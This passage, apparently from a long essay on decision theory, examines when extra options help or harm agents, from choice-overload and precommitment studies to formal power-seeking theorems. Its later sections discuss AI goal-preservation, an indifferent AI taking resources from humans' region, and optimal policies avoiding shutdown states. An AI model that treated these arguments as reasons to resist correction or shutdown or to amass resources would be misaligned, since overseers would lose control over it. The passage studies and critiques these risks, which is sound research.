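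People often reply that an agent can ignore the options it doesn't need, and in this example they are right. An agent that can stop at any point does best by taking the first option worth more than about 0.86. At that threshold, the expected gain from one more inspection is 0.01. The agent will make about seven inspections on average and end up with about 0.86 after deducting 0.01 for each. Making the list longer does no harm, because all the uninspected options look equally promising and the agent can skip any of them.

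The reply fails if someone adds many worthless options that the agent can't recognise without inspecting them. Suppose 91 of every 100 options are now worthless and the other 9 are like the originals. The agent should now accept anything above about 0.53. On average, it will need around 24 inspections and end up with about 0.53 after subtracting their cost. The original options are all still available and worth as much as before, but finding them costs more. If the worthless options were labelled, the agent would again end up with 0.86. So an agent can ignore surplus options without loss only if it can identify them at no cost.

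This is why Gallow says it isn't irrational to want to choose from a curated list. The person who made the list has already inspected the options. Options that arrive after the agent has found one it likes are also harmless, since it can keep that one and ignore the rest.

### Paying to keep doors open

People sometimes pay to keep options that they would do better to let go. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) demonstrated this with a computer game. Players saw three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a small random amount of money. They had a fixed number of clicks, and switching rooms used one up without earning anything. In one version, the doors were always available. In the other, each click shrank the doors to the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door that a player neglected for 15 clicks disappeared for good. Clicking on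 a shrinking door restored it to full size.

The first experiment gave 157 participants 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click, so the most profitable plan was to pick any room and stay there. When the doors stayed open, participants changed rooms 7.5 times on average and earned 8 percent less than if they had stayed in one room. When the doors could disappear, they changed rooms 16.7 times on average and earned 14 percent less.

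Shin and Ariely acknowledge that those losses don't prove the players were irrational. The players didn't know what the rooms paid, so it made sense to try them, and to do so soon if a door might vanish. A second experiment, with 105 participants and 50 clicks, therefore gave some players a practice round and told others in advance that the rooms had the same average payoff. The information reduced switching somewhat, but the threat of losing a door had about as much effect as before. Players whose doors could disappear kept visiting all three rooms until about click 27, while the others had dropped one by about click 10.

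In a third experiment, some players also had to pay 3 cents each time they changed rooms. They switched an average of 6.7 times, compared with 10.8 for players who paid no fee, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The fee didn't remove the effect of the shrinking doors. Across both groups, players switched an average of 13.3 times when doors could disappear and 5.4 times when they couldn't.

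The last experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or disliked losing things. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time, using only the click it always took to enter a room. A disappearing door took away none of their options, so someone who cared only about flexibility should have behaved as if the doors were permanent. But these players switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that the main motive was an aversion to loss.

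The gap between 10.4 and 6.1 is good evidence that flexibility wasn't the only motive. Ruling out any role for flexibility is harder, because the experiment divided 91 people among five versions of the game and could easily have missed a modest difference between 10.4 and 12.8. The stakes were also tiny (a perfect player in the first experiment would have earned about $3), and people may be more careful with a career or a house.

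These players are the reverse of Gallow's billionaire case, since they pursued options that weren't worth what they gave up for them. Their behaviour also shows a limit of Kreps's theorem. Players rescued doors even when they could bring them back for free, so the chance of wanting a room later can't explain the rescue, though an observer might describe it that way. People may cling to options more because they dislike losing them than because the options are useful.

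### Choice overload

Psychologists have also looked for the opposite reaction, called *choice overload*, in which extra options make people less likely to choose anything or less satisfied with what they choose. In the best-known study, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. About 3 percent of the shoppers who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with about 30 percent at the smaller one.

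Later researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, a 2008 attempt to repeat the jam study in an upscale German supermarket found no effect, and neither did similar experiments with chocolates and jelly beans. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero. But the results varied considerably, with some studies finding strong overload and others finding that a larger selection helped.

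An average of zero can therefore hide real effects in both directions. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult, the options are complex, people are unsure what they want, or they are trying to minimise effort. Once the analysis accounted for these four factors, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant.

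Victor Mejía's 2025 meta-analysis, summarised in the Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety*, suggests that each item added to a selection contributes less than the last to how varied it seems to shoppers. People easily see the difference between 5 items and 10, but not between 150 and 160, though they may still have to search through the extra ten.

The four circumstances that Chernev and colleagues identified roughly match the search example. Each option takes more effort to inspect when the decision is difficult or the options are complex, and people who don't know what they want can't easily tell which options to skip. Someone who is trying to save effort will also be more bothered by having to search. But a shopper who already knows which jam she wants may be no worse off in front of a longer shelf, provided that she can still find it.

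## Agents that gain by removing their own options

An option can harm an agent that will use it badly, even if it takes no time or resources to acquire or consider. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses learns that the Sirens' singing enchants every sailor who hears it, and that their beach is heaped with the bones of earlier visitors. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with this passage, and economists and philosophers have used it ever since as the standard case of an agent that gains by giving up an option.

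Without the ropes, Ulysses could sail past the Sirens or steer towards them. With the ropes, he can only sail past. The proof that a free extra option never hurts implies that the first menu is at least as good, but it assumes that whoever chooses from the menu ranks the options by u, the agent's present utilities. Once the singing starts, Ulysses will rank them differently. If we write w for his utilities at that point, the menu is worth

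v(M) = u(the option in M with the highest w).

An extra option lowers this value if it scores highest under w but scores lower under u than the option Ulysses would otherwise have chosen. Premise 4, that the agent's later choices will serve its present goals, can therefore fail even when no other player is involved.

### Plans that the agent will not follow

An agent can have Ulysses' problem without an outside temptation like the Sirens. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that the way an agent discounts the future can be enough to put it in conflict with its later self.

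Suppose an agent weights today's rewards by 1, tomorrow's by 0.6 and those of the day after by 0.5. It can have a reward of 10 on Saturday or 15 on Sunday. On Friday, Saturday's reward is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to it and Sunday's is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so it plans to wait for Sunday. On Saturday, the immediate reward is worth 10 and Sunday's is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, so it takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new since Friday.

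If the weights were 1, 0.6 and 0.36, each extra day would reduce a reward's value by the same proportion, and the agent would prefer Saturday's reward on both days. Strotz proved that when weights depend only on how far away a date is, an agent is sure to stick to its plans only if the weights follow this pattern, λ(t) = kᵗ, where t is the delay and k is a constant. A fondness for champagne on one's birthday causes no conflict, because it depends on the date itself, not on how far away it is.

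Now suppose the agent can also have 7 on Friday. Its choice depends on whether it foresees that it will change its mind and whether it can do anything about that.

| Agent | What it does | Value as judged on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the change | Turns down Friday's 7, then takes Saturday's 10 | 6 |
| Foresees it but can't bind itself | Takes Friday's 7 | 7 |
| Foresees it and can remove Saturday's option | Waits for Sunday's 15 | 7.5 |

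Strotz called the first kind of agent a spendthrift. The second follows what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually carry out. The third uses precommitment, and would pay up to 0.5 to remove the option of being paid on Saturday. Strotz did something similar when he chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

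He thought the real puzzle was why people don't do this more often, and his answer was uncertainty. Suppose, leaving Friday's offer aside, that an emergency might make Saturday's reward worth 40 to the agent instead of 10. Removing the Saturday option gains 1.5 if there is no emergency and loses 0.6 × 40 − 7.5 = 16.5 if there is one, so removing it is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is below about 8 percent. An agent that distrusts its later self still has to weigh the value of flexibility against the risk that its later self will choose badly.

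### Temptation without a change of goals

In Strotz's model, the earlier and later selves want different things. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explained the wish for a smaller menu without assuming any change in preferences. Their decision-maker chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Each meal has a value u, which is what it is worth to her if nothing else is available, and a value v, which measures how tempting it is. A menu is worth

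U(M) = max (u + v) − max v,

where each maximum is over the meals on the menu. Let salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and let a burger have u = 1 and v = 3.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and burger | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Burger | 4 | 3 | 1 |

When both are available, she orders the salad because its u + v is 5 and the burger's is 4. But resisting the burger lowers her utility by 3, so in the morning she would give up as much as 3 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers. If the burger's v were 5, its u + v would be 6 and she would order it. The menu would then be worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

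Kreps's axiom that a larger menu is never worse fails here. Gul and Pesendorfer replace it with Set Betweenness, the condition that if an agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the two combined no more than A and no less than B. They prove that a ranking of menus satisfies this condition and the usual axioms of expected utility exactly when it fits their formula.

When she resists the burger, she chooses the lunch she had wanted in the morning, so premise 4 holds in a narrow sense. The proof still fails because the salad is worth less to her when there is a burger to resist, just as going without a prenatal test was worth less to the couple once they could have taken one. We could save the theorem by again treating "salad" and "salad with a burger available" as different options, but she would still have good reason to avoid the burger restaurant.

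When Gul and Pesendorfer's decision-maker gives in to temptation, she behaves exactly like one of Strotz's agents, but the two models differ on who benefits from removing the burger from the menu. Strotz regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so binding the later self helps one of them at the expense of another. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has a single set of preferences and is simply better off without the temptation.

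Their formula counts only the most tempting item. If the restaurant added a cake with the same u and v as the burger, the menu would still be worth 2, although many people would find two temptations harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that temptations might accumulate. A later paper, *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argues that Set Betweenness rules out several plausible kinds of temptation.

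### A savings account that locks the client out

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people want such restrictions when offered them. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they designed an account from which clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 percent interest as the bank's ordinary account. Clients could also leave their savings untouched in the ordinary account, so it offered everything the new one did, plus the option of withdrawing early. The new account did allow early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, if the client provided documents. These exceptions preserved some of the flexibility that Strotz thought people would be reluctant to lose.

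The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited clients in one group, talked to them about saving and offered them the new account. They gave a second group the same talk without the offer, and the third group got no visit. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202, or 28 percent, opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group without visits. This difference was about 82 percent of the offer group's average savings at the start, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level. Average savings rose by 288 pesos more in the offer group than among clients who heard only the talk, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the share of clients who increased their savings, which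 was 10 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the group without visits and about 6 points higher than among those who heard only the talk. Both differences were significant. However, half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos.

Ashraf and colleagues had also asked everyone whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, then repeated the question with delays of six and seven months. About 28 percent were more impatient about the near choice than the distant one, as Strotz's theory would suggest, while 20 percent showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers attribute mostly to noise. Women who were more impatient about the near choice were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this too was significant only at the 10 percent level. There was no clear effect for men.

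Some clients may have wanted to keep the money from relatives rather than from themselves. Married women were no more likely than single women to open the account, so husbands were probably not the main reason. But single women in the Philippines often live with their extended families, so the result doesn't rule out other relatives.

Even so, more than a quarter of the clients accepted a restriction that the bank paid them nothing for, and they did it to build up savings. When premise 4 fails, an agent may end up with more resources by giving up options than by keeping them.

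### Paying to avoid free information

An agent whose goals never change can also have reason to distrust its later choices. Gallow describes a case called "Pay for Ignorance", in which the agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. It goes as follows:

1. Yesterday, experimenters analysed the agent's program and predicted whether it would hand over one paperclip at stage 2. If they predicted that it would, they gave it 100 paperclips. Their predictions are never wrong, and the agent knows all this.
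2. At stage 1, the agent can pay 90 paperclips. If it pays, the experimenters keep their prediction secret. If it doesn't, they tell the agent what they predicted.
3. At stage 2, the agent can hand over one paperclip or refuse.

Gallow assumes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Suppose the agent reaches stage 2 without knowing the prediction. It could infer that the experimenters had given it 100 if it learned that it hands over the paperclip, and that they had given it nothing if it learned that it refuses. The first would be better news, so it hands over the paperclip.

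Now suppose the agent knows what the experimenters predicted. It already knows whether it has the 100 paperclips, so handing one over would give it no further evidence that it has them and would leave it with one fewer. It therefore refuses, and because the experimenters foresaw this, they gave it nothing.

The agent can work out both outcomes at stage 1. If it doesn't give up 90 paperclips, it will hear the prediction, refuse at stage 2 and end up with 0. If it does, it won't hear the prediction, so it will hand over one more paperclip and end up with 100 − 91 = 9. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, even though hearing it is free.

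Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof treats the probability of each result as fixed while the agent decides what to do. Here, the probability of hearing "we predicted that you would pay" depends on what the agent would do after hearing it. The experimenters have no goals in the story and have already acted, so they aren't players in a game, but their prediction isn't independent of the agent as the weather would be.

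The agent reasoned by *sophisticated choice*. It first worked out what it would do at the last stage, then made the earlier decision taking that as given. Strotz's consistent planners do the same. The less orthodox alternative is *resolute choice*, in which the agent selects the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility. The best plan here is to keep the 90 paperclips, listen to the prediction and hand over one paperclip anyway. An agent that will follow this plan through gets 100 and keeps 99. It doesn't need to give up paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, because the prediction won't change what it does.

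The difficulty with resolute choice comes at stage 2, when the agent knows it has its 100 paperclips and gives one away for nothing. A defender can reply that agents that would refuse at that point never receive the 100. Expected utility theory doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because we can use it to rank either whole plans or single acts, and the two rankings differ here.

An agent that can bind its future self avoids the dispute, since it can make itself unable to refuse at stage 2. It behaves just like a resolute agent, as Gallow notes, but it succeeds by removing one of its own options.

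Gallow says that nothing depends on his choice of evidential decision theory, though someone who prefers *causal* decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause, would need a different example. A causal agent would refuse at stage 2 whether or not it knew the prediction, so it would not pay to avoid learning it and would end up with 0.

### Attitudes to risk that make information unwelcome

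The standard argument for free information also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and one of the axioms behind expected utility is *independence*. Under this axiom, if you prefer lottery B to lottery A, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you B if some event happens, and a third lottery C otherwise, to the same gamble with A in place of B.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates this axiom will sometimes turn down free information. Suppose you prefer B to A, but you prefer a gamble that gives you A if some event has happened and C if it hasn't to the same gamble with B in place of A. Before you choose a gamble, someone offers to tell you whether the event has happened. If you listen and it has happened, you will choose B. If it hasn't, you will get C. Listening therefore amounts to choosing the gamble with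 B, and you prefer the other one, so you should decline to listen.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits such preferences. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example based on this theory with two lotteries, which we'll call cautious and bold.

| Lottery | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
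| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent values a lottery by starting from its worst outcome and adding each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring reduces the weight of improvements that are uncertain, which makes the agent averse to risk. Today the lotteries are worth

cautious: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.28

bold: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14

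so the agent prefers the cautious one. If it then learns that state 3 hasn't occurred, the probabilities of the first two states rise to 1/3 and 2/3. The cautious lottery is now worth about 1.11 and the bold one about 1.22, so the agent switches. If it learns that state 3 has occurred, both lotteries pay 0 and its choice doesn't matter. Listening therefore gives it the bold lottery's payoffs, worth 0.14 today, when it could have had 0.28 by not listening. An expected utility maximiser would choose the bold lottery with or without the news, so the news would do it no harm.

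Agents who satisfy independence never decline free information, and Wakker thought this was a reason to accept independence. Buchak (2010) drew the opposite conclusion in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, arguing that it can be rational, given the agent's practical goals, not to look for more evidence if the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. In the example, the news misleads the agent in state 1, causing a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 2.

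Resolute choice helps here too. The agent can listen and then take the cautious lottery whatever it hears, which is worth 0.28, the same as not listening. Ye argues more generally that more free evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever of its available plans looked best beforehand. Wakker's argument likewise depends on the agent being unable to fix its later choice in advance.

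### How much would greater rationality help?

A sufficiently rational agent would avoid several of these problems. An agent that discounts at a constant rate, feels no temptation and satisfies independence has no use for the locked savings account and no reason to refuse Ye's information. Omohundro expected systems that can rewrite themselves to become more like this. But for the agent in the Saturday example, becoming more consistent would itself be a form of precommitment, because rewriting its discounting on Friday would ensure that it couldn't take the 10 on Saturday.

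"Pay for Ignorance" is harder to dismiss, because its agent already has stable goals, makes no mistakes in reasoning and maximises expected utility at every step. The objection that a truly rational agent would be resolute rests on a disputed claim about what rationality requires. If we make resoluteness part of the definition of a rational agent, we still have to show that a given agent meets that definition.

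Limited perception can also give an agent reason to avoid evidence. Ye describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, the agent can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two beside it. It may decline to bet, or bet on "even" or "odd", winning 40 cents if it is right and losing 60 if it is wrong. Without looking, it should decline. If it looks when the hand is at 1, it can rule out only position 3, so it becomes two-thirds confident in "even", bets on it and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so an expected utility maximiser that foresees this would rather not look.

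The example requires that the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. Otherwise, it could work out that only position 1 leaves those three possibilities. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. If it is, better reasoning may not help, because the agent is limited by what it can perceive about its own situation.

Finally, a rational agent may have its goals changed by something outside its control. Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires will tend to protect them. In his simplest case, the agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to pick the first prize. It therefore compares the single outcome of changing its desires with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If its values for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.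 However, an agent that wants to keep its goals may still be unable to.

Omohundro's book-loving agent, which fears that an arsonist will give it the goal of burning books, can gain by refusing free money. Suppose the money would be worth 10 to its library if it keeps its present goal and −40 if the arsonist succeeds. By its present standards, the agent should refuse the money if it thinks the arsonist has more than a 20 percent chance of success. Accepting might be better if the agent can spend some of the money on protecting its goal, since that would lower the arsonist's chances.

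## Theorems that link resources and power to more options

Two groups of researchers have built mathematical models of Premise 2, the intuitive claim that resources and power add options. In the first model, an agent holds resources and can spend them. The second model has no resources and measures an agent's power in a situation by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Both groups prove theorems, but their assumptions about cost and other agents matter as much as the proofs.

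### A universe divided into regions

Some of Omohundro's critics replied that a powerful AI system with no interest in humans would leave them alone, since there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines this reply with a model in which an agent can be indifferent to one part of the universe and still have a use for what is in it.

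Their universe consists of n regions, and each region i is in some state sᵢ. At every time step, the agent divides as many of its resources as it likes among the regions and keeps the rest in reserve. It then chooses an action in each region. The available actions depend on the resources it has sent there, though it can always halt without using any. Two rules determine what happens next:

- A region's next state depends only on its present state and on the agent's action in that region.
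- Each region returns some set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set the agent sent. The agent's new stock is everything the regions return plus everything it kept in reserve.

Resources needn't be physical. A technology can count as a resource if it lets the agent convert other resources. We can represent space travel by regions where the agent's actions have no effect until it has spent certain resources to get there.

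When the agent stops, it adds up the values of the regions' final states:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent chooses the feasible strategy that maximizes this total. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of region i, the agent is indifferent to that region, so anything it does there is only a means to something else.

### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it returns nothing beyond the resources the agent put in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in and at least one action returns something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy that the panels later replace. But the definition requires the action at each step to return at least what it used, so the panels qualify only if one step is long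 enough for them to replace that energy.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy leaves it enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

To see why, suppose an optimal strategy takes only null actions in region i. If the agent replaces them with the cheap lunch, its stock is at least as large at every step, so it can still take the same actions in the other regions, and those regions end in the same states. The agent doesn't care how region i ends, so its total utility is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal.

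This shows only that the agent does not prefer leaving the resources to taking them. If it already has all it can use, it may be indifferent. The second theorem adds a condition that makes the resources useful.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without new resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan b in the other regions, and that

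U(b) > u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

In the proof, the lunch and plan b together are worth U(b) plus whatever constant value the agent gives region i. A strategy with only null actions in region i is worth at most u plus the same constant, so it can't be optimal.

**Theorem 3.** Now suppose the agent does care about region i, and let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if

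U(b) > u + Δ.

At worst, taking the resources moves region i from its best possible state to its worst. This loses Δ, which is less than the gain elsewhere.

The inequalities in Theorems 2 and 3 are versions of premise 3, that the added options are worth more than what the agent gives up to get them. The theorems assume this and derive what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are useful because they show that a critic has to deny the assumption, by arguing that the agent would give up more to collect Earth's resources than they are worth to it. Pointing out that space contains far more energy than Earth isn't enough, because an agent that can use both will take both.

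Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible. They estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about ten times as much energy on average. This is evidence that there is energy to take, but the model does not specify how many resources an agent would use in taking it.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s weighted by how much the agent cares about that region.

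In a small case, region G starts as 000 and has weight 1. Region H starts as 101 and has weight w. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent takes nothing from H, the best it can do in G is to burn one bit and use the energy to turn another into a 1, so u = 1. If it burns all three bits in H, it has enough energy to turn every bit in G into a 1, so u = 3. An agent that is indifferent to H will therefore burn every bit in H. In general, if the agent is indifferent to one region and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

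What happens when the agent does care about H depends on how much:

| Weight w on region H | What the agent does in H | Final state of H | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Burns everything | XXX | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Burns the 0 and keeps the 1s | 1X1 | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | Turns the 0 into a 1 | 111 | 1 + 3w |

H is worth at most 3w and at least 0, so Δ = 3w. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees a non-null action in H when 3 > 1 + 3w, or w < 2/3. However, the agent burns H's 0 for any weight w up to 1. An agent may therefore take resources from a region even when the theorem's sufficient condition fails.

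In the last row, the agent takes nothing from H but still rewrites it. Anyone who lived in H and liked the pattern 101 would be disappointed in all three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude the same about humans, because human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's. That conclusion depends on a claim about which goals real systems will have. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers choose the weights and could make H's weight large.

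### Where the model makes resources harmless

Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their theorems with the remark that resources are "never detrimental", because they can only give the agent more freedom of action. This is true in their model because the rule about reserves lets the agent set aside any surplus and do exactly what it would have done without it. Any strategy that is feasible with a small stock is therefore also feasible with a larger one. The larger stock's menu contains the smaller one's, so by the proof for menus the larger stock is worth at least as much.

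The reserve never decays, and the agent doesn't have to store, insure or guard it. The agent also doesn't have to work out how to use the reserve, because the model automatically gives it the best strategy. The model therefore omits the expense and effort of holding options and working out how to use them, which can outweigh their benefits in real life.

Delay also doesn't lower the agent's utility, which depends only on the final state, and the agent can take as many steps as it likes to get there. Gallow's agent, which wants to bring you milk as soon as possible, doesn't fit the model unless we add a clock to the state of some region. The model's agent chooses its whole strategy at the start by a single utility function, so its goals can't change along the way, which builds premise 4 into the model.

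The model also assumes premise 5, that nobody else changes their behaviour in response, though less completely. Each region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there. So if the agent strips region 1 of resources, the inhabitants of region 2 can't respond by arming themselves before it reaches them. Inhabitants can react to how the agent treats them, and can even destroy resources it sends. But they can't respond to its treatment of anyone else or to the size of its stock, and nobody else can affect its reserve. The model therefore leaves out the main ways in which the agent's wealth could provoke others.

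Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge much of this. Their model covers other agents only insofar as the agent can predict how each region will respond to its actions, and they leave rivals of similar power for future research. They also note that real regions have no sharp boundaries and that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment. Their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent threats to the agent's survival only crudely, for example by a rule that the agent loses all useful actions once some region enters a certain state.

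### Measuring power by the average goal

The other model comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in which Turner and colleagues use the *Markov decision process*, a standard tool from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects R(s) at every step it spends in state s. The agent never stops, so its rewards have to be discounted to keep their total finite. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Strotz showed that this pattern of discounting leads to consistent plans.

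A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest discounted total reward from every starting state. In Tarsney's decision trees, by contrast, every path ends and the agent cares only about the final outcome.

In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can never leave whichever it chooses. Shutdown is a single state. The right room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can stay in either of those two or move between them. The left room is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of its two further states.

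Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions* to compare what the agent can do from different states. A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the agent is in one state of the right room, A. If it moves to the other state, B, and stays there, it makes one visit to A and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 discounted visit to B. If A's reward is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, the policy's value is 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1. A state's visit distributions represent the options available from it. The shutdown state has only one, in which the agent visits only that state.

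Write V*(s, γ) for the value of the best policy starting from s. POWER, in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect where it already is. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

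Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down will collect the same reward R at every future step, for a total of (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × R = γ/(1 − γ) × R. The factor in front cancels the fraction, leaving the average of R:

POWER(shutdown) = 1/2.

An agent in state A or B of the right room can spend every future step in whichever of the two has the higher reward. The same cancellation leaves the average of the larger of two draws:

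POWER(right room) = 2/3.

As in the search example, the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so a third state would raise POWER to 3/4 and a fourth to 4/5. The left room falls between the values for one state (1/2) and two states (2/3), because the agent can stay in only one of its two states. If the other state is better, the agent can be there only every other step. For a very patient agent, the POWER of the state where it can stay is therefore 7/12, or about 0.58.

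POWER is close to Kreps's value for a menu, with reward functions in place of the diner's moods. But the diner doesn't yet know what she will want, while an agent following an optimal policy acts on one particular reward function. Only an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal is uncertain here, and an agent that knows its own goal has no need to keep options open for other goals.

### What "most" goals means

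POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. If we were certain that the agent gets a reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. To reach conclusions that don't depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues count *permutations*. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. One quantity is at least as large as another "for most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, it is strictly larger in at least as many of the reassigned versions as it is strictly smaller.

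A simple fork shows how the count works. Going left leads to one final outcome, L. Going right leads to a hallway, from which the agent can reach any of three final outcomes, X, Y or Z. The agent stays forever at the outcome it reaches. Suppose it cares only about its long-run average reward, so any reward in the hallway doesn't matter, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. L gets the 4 in 6 of them, and X, Y or Z gets it in the other 18, so going right is best in three quarters of the cases.

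The same fraction holds if the rewards are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution, because each outcome is then equally likely to be the best and three of the four are on the right.

The count doesn't predict what an agent with a known goal will do. If the agent's only reward is at L, it will go left. The statement about most reward functions is still true, because moving that reward to X, Y or Z would make the agent go right. The definition also ignores ties, so "most" can mean an equal number of cases on each side. If all four outcomes have the same reward, for example, the condition holds with no cases on either side. The three-to-one majority comes from counting outcomes in this fork. The general theorems guarantee only that at least as many cases favor the side with more options as favor the other side.

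### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on a definition of when one state has a counterpart for every option in another, even if the outcomes differ. A set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of a second set if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every distribution in the second set into one in the first. The right room contains a copy of the left room, but not the other way round. Turner and colleagues can leave out any visit distribution that is not uniquely optimal for any reward function, such as endlessly alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.

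**Proposition 6.6.** If the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of those available from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, whatever the discount rate.

**Proposition 6.9.** Suppose an agent at state s can take action a or a′, and the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′.

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward distributions.
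- If the agent at s can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions or an equivalent one, then a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as a′.

In both propositions, the reverse statement fails at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 if the larger set also has something useful outside the copy.

To see why the second part of Proposition 6.9 holds, we can add a second hallway to the fork, on the way to L. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, we can swap the rewards of the two hallways and swap the rewards of L and X. The right side can then give the agent everything the left side gave it before, and the left side is worth no more than the right side was, so the agent should go right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours going left has its own partner that favours going right. At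 least as many reward functions therefore favour going right as going left.

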